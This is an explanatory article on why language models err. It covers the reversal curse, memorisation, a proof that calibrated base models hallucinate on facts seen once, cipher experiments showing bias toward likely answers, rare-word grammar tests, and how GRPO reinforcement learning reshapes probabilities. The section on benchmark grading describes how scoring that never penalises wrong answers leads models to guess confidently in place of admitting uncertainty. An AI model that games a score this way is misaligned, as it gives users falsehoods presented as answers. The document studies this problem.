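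Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the direction of the question. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't say what B is. In Calderon and colleagues' example, a model can say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band first played there. The training loss may explain this, because a sentence that mentions "Oasis" before "Boardwalk" trains the model to predict "Boardwalk" from "Oasis", but not "Oasis" from "Boardwalk".

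Current models still find it slightly harder to recall a fact in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question ran in the original direction and 74% when it ran backwards, and a chain of thought cut the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. So the models do store a link in both directions, but have trouble producing the answer when the question doesn't list it as an option.

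### Copying whole passages

Repetition in the training text can make a model memorize whole passages as well as facts. A long excerpt from a passage usually has only one continuation in the training text, and each further copy of the passage pushes the model's probability for that continuation closer to 1. A common test for memorization is to prompt a model with 32 tokens from a training document and check whether greedy decoding produces the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to the Pythia models.

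A small increase in the probability of each correct token can make a model much more likely to reproduce a long passage. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and samples at temperature 1, it reproduces a 32-token passage in about 3% of attempts. At 0.99 per token, it succeeds in 72%.

Carlini and colleagues found in 2023, as Smith and colleagues summarise it, that larger models memorise more of their training text, and that any model memorises a sequence more readily the more often it appears. *FictionalQA* (2025) confirmed the effect of repetition using invented documents that no model could have seen before. At first the models almost never reproduced the last 50 tokens of a document exactly. The rate rose with each pass over the documents, until the strongest models had memorised all the endings. The rate stayed near zero for invented documents left out of the training.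 *Position* (2025), a paper about privacy, draws on earlier studies to argue that exact extraction usually requires a fair amount of repetition, and that text seen fewer than four times carries little risk.

Language models sometimes reproduce a text because it is predictable, not because they memorised it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a model could complete many training documents word for word, especially software licences, and cites earlier work in which models completed texts whose exact wording they had never seen. Licences are so formulaic that a model can predict one after seeing similar ones. To separate memorisation from prediction, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a model trained on certain code with a reference model that wasn't, and counted a function as memorised only if the first model reproduced it and the second didn't.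 The reference model also reproduced a lot of the code nearly word for word, so a plain count of matches overstates memorisation.

Whether repetition leads to copying also depends on the loss. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models, inserted passages from old books into the training text up to 128 times. They used a modified loss that skips some tokens, so the models were never trained to predict every token in a passage. According to *Apertus* (2025), neither the 8-billion nor the 70-billion-parameter model reproduced the passages at any number of repetitions tested.

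### Why a good fit to true text still produces errors

Models repeat some of the false statements in their training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof can't apply to every possible model, because a program that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. But such a program fits the training text very badly, so the proof has to start from how well a model fits that text.

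The analysis is limited to plausible texts, such as statements of a person's birthday. These divide into a set $V$ of $|V|$ valid texts and a set $E$ of $|E|$ errors. The training distribution $p$ gives all its probability to valid texts. The base model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $E$.

Now take a different task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Someone draws a text and asks whether it is valid. Half the time the text comes from the training distribution, and half the time it is an error picked at random, with every error equally likely. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: answer "valid" if $\hat p$ gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, and "error" otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of texts that this classifier gets wrong. Then

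$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, measures calibration. $A$ is the set of texts above the threshold, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give this set.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each leads to errors in what the model writes:

1. It accepts a false text. Each false text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so this adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the misclassification rate. But the text is above the threshold, so the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is over twice as much.
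2. It rejects true texts. Suppose the rejected true texts have a total probability of $m$ in the training distribution, which adds $m/2$ to the misclassification rate. The model must give the texts below the threshold a total of at least $m-\delta$. The true ones among them can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The remainder goes to false texts.

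Adding the two cases gives the bound.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 people, people write about all of them equally often, and every text states one person's birthday. That makes 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors. The training text mentions 800 of these people, and the model has memorised their birthdays perfectly. Texts about the other 200 have 20% of the probability in the training distribution. With no information about their birthdays, the model can do no better than to spread that 20% evenly over their 200 × 365 = 73,000 possible birthday statements. Each one gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

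The classifier therefore rejects 200 true statements, which make up 10% of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003, and $\delta$ is zero because the 800 memorised statements have a total probability of 0.8 in both distributions. This gives a lower bound of 0.197 on the error rate, and the actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

### Facts that appear exactly once

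The example assumed that missing facts make up 20% of what people write. Nobody can observe that share directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once.

Removing a random birthday mention from the training text and treating it as the next one to arrive shows why. The mention is new if the remaining text never gives that person's birthday, and the chance of this is the share of birthday mentions that are the only one for their person. If that share is 20%, about 20% of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated base model gets nearly all of these wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

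The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday 98 times and two strangers' birthdays once each, the rate is only 2%, even though two of the three people are mentioned only once. In the proof, the model may memorise every once-mentioned fact. Those facts are used only to indicate how many others are missing.

The full theorem has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

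$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the share of one-off mentions, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday), and $N$ is the number of training examples. For a share of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is only 8% with a million examples, but 18% with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the share of one-offs, so no stronger general bound is possible.

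### What the argument depends on

Calibration is the main assumption, and the cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect it. If $\delta$ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some constant, then rescaling so that the total is 1, would lower the loss. Training that can make such a simple adjustment will therefore tend to bring $\delta$ toward zero. OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions and found that it was good for the base version of GPT-4 and worse after reinforcement learning.

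A model that answers "I don't know" escapes the bound by giving up calibration. In the example with 1,000 people, the model could move the 20% of probability that it had spread over invented birthdays to "I don't know". It would then make no errors, but because the training text never contained that answer, $\delta$ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. The theorem also allows training text that contains some "I don't know" answers, and a calibrated model then abstains as often as the text does. That doesn't help much, because the people who wrote the text abstained when they lacked a fact themselves, and the model needs to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, even one they knew.

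Kalai and colleagues disagree with earlier writers who called hallucinations inevitable, arguing that this is true only of base models. They point out that a system that used a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" whenever neither could supply the answer, would never hallucinate.

The birthday theorem also assumes that the right answer is random, with no pattern to narrow it down. *Innovation* (2026), which extends a 2024 version of the theorem, describes two similar conditions in that version. Under the stricter one, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. The weaker one allows these likelihoods to differ by up to a fixed factor. Many real facts are easier to guess than a birthday. For instance, a person's name is some evidence of their nationality, so a model can do better on nationalities than the share of one-offs would suggest.

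A more serious limit is that models also make mistakes about facts that are repeated in their training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the paper, that follow-up experiments largely support the link between one-off facts and hallucination. But they concede that the link doesn't explain invented references. Publications usually appear in many places, so few should be one-offs, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. They attribute this to the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would.

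Calderon and colleagues were not replying to this argument, but their results suggest the same conclusion. If the best models have stored over 95% of a set of facts and still can't recall a quarter of them, missing facts can't be the main cause of their errors on that set. The general inequality still holds, because it applies to any model and any kind of error. But it shows only that a calibrated model will write falsehoods if its probabilities don't separate true from false, not why they fail to. The one-off theorem explains that failure for rare facts that no pattern predicts. For better-known facts, the evidence favours weak recall as the explanation.

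### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration, so it could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. Kalai and colleagues think this hasn't fully worked because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has an answer that is 30% likely to be right. Under this grading, writing it down earns 0.3 points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Even a 1% chance is worth taking. If a wrong answer costs one point, the guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 on average, and abstaining is better. In general, with a penalty of $L$ points, an answer is worth giving only if its probability of being right is above $L/(1+L)$:

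| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 30% guess | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. Developers use such scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models, which favours models that guess. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, it also favours guessing over abstaining, because a guess may be correct.

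Accuracy alone can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. The later GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

In the 2026 paper, four leading models of late 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice and, to reduce errors, abstained if their two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With a penalty of one point per error, the same change raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

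Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In their experiment, models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the consistency check, and would have done better by never answering. The researchers changed only the prompts and didn't train any model under the new grading, so it remains unclear how much of the problem better grading would remove.

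## Why common tasks and likely answers come out better

McCoy and colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models would have more trouble decoding a strange message than an ordinary one, even when the prompt explains the code, which determines every letter of the answer. They based this on the fact that models get most of their training from predicting internet text. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They also expected a smaller, less regular advantage when the question is a likely piece of text. These predictions concern relative error rates and don't imply that models are incapable of rare tasks or unlikely answers.

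### How a likely wrong answer can win

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Bayes' rule splits the probability of a decoded answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

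The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the coded text fits a candidate answer. The second, the prior, is the probability of that answer as a piece of text, regardless of the coded text. A perfect decoder gives the right answer a likelihood of 1 and every other answer 0, so the prior makes no difference. But a neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so several candidates remain possible and the prior helps decide between them.

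Suppose the message is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and a model has decoded everything except the last word, "bjy". With invented numbers:

| Candidate | Fit with "bjy" | Probability as text | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl (right) | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 2% |
| own (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 98% |

This model decodes the cipher quite well, since "owl" fits the code 90 times better than "own". But "own" is 5,000 times more likely at the end of that sentence, so the model strongly favors it. The model would favor "owl" only if the fit of "own" fell below about 0.0002. If the message had really ended in "own", a much less accurate decoder would have got it right.

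GPT-4 did write "own" here. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similarly spelled word that made little sense. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. In one answer, GPT-4 changed a plan to collaborate with otters into a plan to collaborate with others.

The less a model has learned about a cipher, the more the prior should dominate its answers. GPT-4's rot-13 answers differed from the correct text by an average of 3.4 character changes. With a shift of 10, which is rare online, the average was 68.4, and the answers were often famous lines unrelated to the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

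The prior also depends on the rest of the prompt. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word, but one that fits a prompt about ciphers. (The formula describes the problem that a model has to solve. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network calculates the two factors separately.)

### The tests on GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of the answer's probability with sentences that differed in probability but were otherwise alike. They took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. The results below are for GPT-4 at temperature 0. The counting result comes from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which restates the argument in a wider comparison with cognitive science.

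| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |
| Count the letters in a list (30 or 29 of them) | 97% | 17% |

In the last row, 30 is the likely answer because people write that number more often than 29.

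For the effect of the task itself, McCoy and colleagues paired common tasks with rare variants:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 50% or more | Decode a shift of 12 | under 3% |
| Write Pig Latin, most common version | 42% | A rare version | 23% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
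| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse | 32% |

Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its versions differ only in whether they add "way", "hay" or another ending to words that begin with a vowel. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many worked examples. The other formula has no special use.

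The probability of the question mattered less. GPT-4 scored 21% when encoding likely English sentences in rot-13 and 11% on unlikely ones, but the researchers found no significant effect for reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. The main exception was recalling birthdays, where accuracy was much higher for famous people. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of networks' internal workings, also cites findings that models do arithmetic more accurately on common numbers and that induction heads copy rare tokens less reliably, even though copying requires no knowledge of the token.

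Rot-13 also lets us directly compare reading unlikely text with writing it. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 twice returns the original letter. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding gibberish into likely English sentences and only 21% when encoding such sentences into gibberish.

### Difficulty, tokens, wording and memory

Difficulty alone can't explain GPT-4's cipher scores, which were 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. Sorting provides another check. In C4, a public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber mentions of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1, while ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%. In a version of the formula test where both formulas had the same correct answers,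 GPT-4 scored 44% on the temperature formula and 0% on the other.

These comparisons still rest on estimated frequencies, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training text. The estimates also don't predict every result, since rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4 but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives more direct evidence that frequency itself matters. It inserted examples of special tasks into the training text of OLMo models at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and making the examples more frequent improved how the models represented the relevant features.

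Tokenisation, another possible cause, probably can't explain the gap between likely and unlikely answers. A model that receives "bridge" as one token has no direct access to its letters, but GPT-4 still spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. The replacement words in the improbable sentences also had the same length as the originals, and every word in the acronym test had seven letters and two tokens. Tokenisation may explain part of the gap between encoding and decoding, because gibberish breaks into unusual tokens that the model then has to write.

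A prompt's wording also affects accuracy. GPT-4 applied the temperature formula more accurately when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a sentence that only asked for an answer based on an input also helped, for no obvious reason. When multiplying three-digit numbers, GPT-4 scored 46% with digits and 17% with number words in alternating capitals. These differences are a reason to distrust any single accuracy figure, but they don't undermine the comparisons between likely and unlikely answers, which used the same instructions for both. Asking for step-by-step work raised decoding accuracy on the ciphers, but accuracy was still higher for common shifts and likely sentences.

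A different suspicion is that models have memorised coded versions of common words. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, propose this after testing GPT-4o on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o decoded them as follows:

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

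Memorised words may well contribute at a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used and many web pages illustrate. At a shift of 9 there should be few coded words to memorise, yet performance was still twice as good on English words as on nonsense words. The prior explains this better than memorisation does, since a model that is unsure of a letter can guess it from the spelling of a real word, but not from a nonsense word.

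Musawi and Lu also had GPT-4o write out a table of letter substitutions before its answer. Nearly all the tables were correct, but the model often failed to apply them. It got only 10% of the English texts right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, counting encoding and decoding together.

### Models that reason before answering

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1. Performance improved most on the rare tasks. For instance, o1 joined the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and the second letters with 99.9%. On all five pairs of tasks, it did about equally well on the common and the rare variant.

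Scores this high can hide a difference between common and rare versions of a task, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When decoding shift ciphers, o1 did about equally well on shifts of 13 and 12 if the sentences were likely, but it did better on 13, the more common shift, if they were less likely.

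The probability of the answer still made a large difference. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. OpenAI's training had raised accuracy at both ends, but the gap was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports how many tokens it contains. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronym task than on the common versions, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. For the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, the token counts were almost identical.

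A model writes its chain of thought token by token, so the same bias towards likely wording can affect each step. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may also be more likely to produce chains that lead to a plausible-looking answer. They couldn't test either idea because they had no access to the hidden chain of thought. They mention running program code as a possible remedy, because a program shifts letters the same way whether or not the sentence is a common one.

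Altering a familiar task is a harsher test than choosing a rare one, because the old version competes with the new instructions. Programmers count positions in a Python list from 0. In 2023, Wu and colleagues told models to assume that positions start at 1, and accuracy on Python code fell. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes such conflicts with counts. If $c_j$ is the number of times that task $j$ occurs together with a given subject in the training text, the prior probability of that task is

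$$\pi_j=\frac{c_j}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 passages about Python lists count from 0 and the other 10 count from 1. The prior for counting from 1 is 0.001, so the evidence in the prompt has to favour it by more than 999 to 1 to make it more likely than counting from 0. An explicit instruction can be strong enough, but a model that gives the instruction slightly too little weight will revert to counting from 0.

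In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) gave GPT-5 short arithmetic programs in an unusual notation, where "34+7=" means that 3 plus 4 equals 7, and had it fill in the comparison sign. GPT-5 scored 95%. Then they redefined the symbols, so that 9 stood for six and an asterisk for addition, and listed the new meanings in the prompt. GPT-5 no longer gave useful answers within its limit of 2,000 output tokens. Raising the limit didn't solve the problem, although GPT-5 used more tokens than with the ordinary symbols.

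In this case, the old meanings affected both accuracy and the length of reasoning. But the researchers made some of the new meanings deliberately confusing, and people would probably struggle with them too. The test can't separate the effect of rarity from that of a direct clash with the old meanings.

*CipherBank* (2025), a code-breaking benchmark, tested models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found that all of them often got names wrong under two of its ciphers. That fits the Bayesian account, because names are hard to predict from the rest of a sentence. However, the benchmark wasn't designed to isolate the effect of frequency, and names may be difficult for other reasons.

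Nobody seems to have repeated the paired tests on the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in them is unknown. These models probably make few mistakes on a one-sentence cipher, which would leave little room for a gap in accuracy, so the length of their reasoning would be a better measure. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved yes-or-no problems almost perfectly at every reasoning setting, but without reasoning its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. The number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. That experiment varied problem size, not frequency, but counting reasoning tokens could also show whether a rare cipher still takes more reasoning than a common one.

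### Grammar with rare words

A very common grammatical rule can apply to very rare words. If a model has learned the rule separately from the words, it should handle rare words almost as well as common ones. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested this with BLiMP, an existing benchmark that covers 67 patterns of English grammar. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

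The researchers generated 1,000 new pairs per pattern at each of three levels of word frequency. The common words occur between 3 and 300 times per million words of English, and the rarest only once in 6 to 60 million. They tested seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, up to 72 billion parameters. Rare words made both sentences in a pair much less probable, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, from between 76% and 79%.

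Some patterns suffered far more than this average suggests. For the figures below, the researchers asked six of the base models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "yes":

| Pattern | Accuracy with common words | Change with the rarest words |
|---|---|---|
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to the nearer of two people | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Passives | 91.4% | −15.1 |
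| Leaving out a verb's object | 87.0% | −14.4 |
| Verbs that can mean causing something to happen | 93.1% | −9.2 |
| Matching a verb to its subject past a distracting noun | 82.3% | +5.0 |

One of the passive pairs is "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". The second is wrong because "flounce" takes no object. The verb's spelling doesn't show this, so a model has to learn it from sentences that contain "flounce". Likewise, a model needs to have learned that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun to tell that "herself" is the right pronoun for one. These are facts about single words, and like birthdays, they mostly have to be learned one at a time rather than worked out from a rule.

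Subject-verb agreement depends on visible endings, so a model can apply it to a noun that rarely appeared in its training data. Rare words can even make agreement easier. In "The man bags", the verb could be mistaken for a common plural noun, and White and Arase suggest that rare words cause less of this confusion.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured the preference. When they compared plain sentence probabilities, accuracy still fell 14 points on passives, but only 1.6 points on omitted objects and almost not at all on the causing verbs. Accuracy on the last two patterns had already been about 20 points lower with common words.

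The small overall decline persisted after White and Arase matched sentences by number of tokens. Unfamiliar word combinations don't explain much either. In the sentences with the rarest words, 86% of the closely linked word pairs never occurred in a large collection of American English, yet average accuracy was only 1.5 points lower than with common words.

Some of the test sentences may be unclear. Three native speakers judged a sample of pairs. On patterns where the models had declined, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%, even excluding the many pairs they couldn't decide. When the researchers kept only pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on these patterns shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

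White and Arase had to estimate how often models had encountered each word. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, could count exactly, because their models had trained on public collections of only 10 million or 100 million words. They swapped words between two sentences and checked whether a model preferred the originals. A swap of "cat" and "boat", for instance, produces a boat sleeping on a mat. From the most frequent to the rarest words, accuracy fell by:

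| What the swap breaks | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 32 points | 29 points |
| Word form ("sleep" for "sleeping") | 20 | 18 |
| Agreement | 13 | 8 |

Accuracy on meaning again fell most for rare words, and accuracy on agreement fell least. With the larger training text, accuracy on agreement no longer rose reliably with word frequency. The larger text also improved accuracy on words that occurred equally often in both texts, so a model learns more from a few occurrences of a word when it has learned more of the rest of the language. For words seen fewer than eight times, adding a training sentence that contained the word to the prompt raised accuracy on meaning by about 5 points.

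Algayres and colleagues offer another explanation for the good results on agreement. If the tokeniser splits "cats" into "cat" and "s", a model can match the "s" to a plural verb without recognising the noun. This rule still works for new words, but it depends on how the tokeniser splits the text.

Even at the level of individual words, a model's judgement of a phrase seems to depend partly on what people write in its place, as well as on how often the phrase occurs. English speakers say "explain the rule to me" and avoid "explain me the rule", although "tell me the rule" is fine. One theory, statistical preemption, holds that learners reject the odd form because they keep seeing another form used where it could have appeared. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using verbs that describe giving or telling. Fine-tuning on text with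 three times as many examples of the usual form strengthened the model's preference for it. If only the number of examples mattered, tripling the unusual form would have had an equal and opposite effect, but it did not. The experiment changed the frequencies of only ten verbs.

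## How reinforcement learning changes the probabilities

The GPT-2 experiment changed the probabilities a model gave to different forms by changing how often each form appeared in its training text. Reinforcement learning can change these probabilities without new training text, because the model learns from the scores its own answers receive.

Next-token prediction reaches its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score of whole answers instead:

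$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes the answer $y$ to a given prompt, and $r(y)$ is the score of that answer, called its reward. The training text doesn't appear in this formula. In the cat example, "roof" was the continuation 10% of the time. Suppose "roof" now earns one point and every other answer earns nothing. A model that copied the training frequencies would earn 0.1 points on average, and only a model that always wrote "roof" would average one point.

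The trained model still writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities, but reinforcement learning changes what those probabilities mean. When a base model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, it is estimating how often texts continue this way. After reinforcement learning, "roof" has a probability of 0.99 because answers with "roof" scored well, and the number no longer estimates anything in the training text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as treating the model as a policy, which should choose the best action, rather than as a generative model, which should produce a varied set of texts.

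### One training step

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a reward.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
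4. The training code shifts the model's parameters so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

For a group of $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model writes 418, 408, 398 and 418. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

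| Answer | Probability before | Times in group | Advantage of each | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 | 50% | 2 | −0.58 | 38% |
| 408 (right) | 25% | 1 | +1.73 | 39% |
| 398 | 25% | 1 | −0.58 | 22% |

In the last column, each number is treated as one token, and the step adds a quarter of an answer's total advantage to its score before the softmax. This step is deliberately far larger than those used in real training.

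The model can learn from a reward even if the program that computes it is a black box. The gradient of the average reward, which gives the direction in which to shift the parameters, is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The second step works because the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ is the gradient of $\pi(y)$ divided by $\pi(y)$. The right-hand side is an average over answers the model writes, so a sample of those answers is enough to estimate it. For each sampled answer, the training code computes the direction that would make the answer more probable and multiplies that direction by its reward. Methods that work this way are called policy gradient methods.

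Replacing the reward with the advantage makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the true gradient, because a model can't make all answers more probable at once. Earlier methods usually trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the average reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

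*DeepSeekMath* also points out that this is close to supervised fine-tuning. Both methods shift the parameters along the gradient of a text's log-probability, with a weight on each token. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed set of examples and every token has a weight of 1. In GRPO, the model writes the text and the weight is mainly the advantage, which can be negative.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. If a token in a good answer has become much more probable than it was when the model wrote that answer, the reward stops raising its probability. This limit matters because developers often use one batch for several updates. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of DeepSeek's reasoning models, the company generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so the model had already changed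 15 times before it was trained on the last one.

In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a 2,000-token solution reaches the right result despite a mistake halfway through, training makes the mistake more probable along with everything else. Over many answers, steps that help should appear more often in the right ones, so the increases in their probability add up, while the changes to other steps mostly cancel out. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each reasoning step separately, which requires a model that can judge the steps.

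Any wording that tends to come with high scores can become more common in this way. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a simple format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when re-examining its work, although the word itself earned no reward. A likely explanation is that answers in which the model stopped to check a step were more often right.

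### The best distribution under a penalty

Developers often don't want a model to chase reward at any cost, since it could lose its fluency or other abilities. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Here it is possible to work out exactly which distribution is best. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Define

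$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. When this replaces the reward in $J_\beta$, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

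The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is $\beta$ times another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best possible model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

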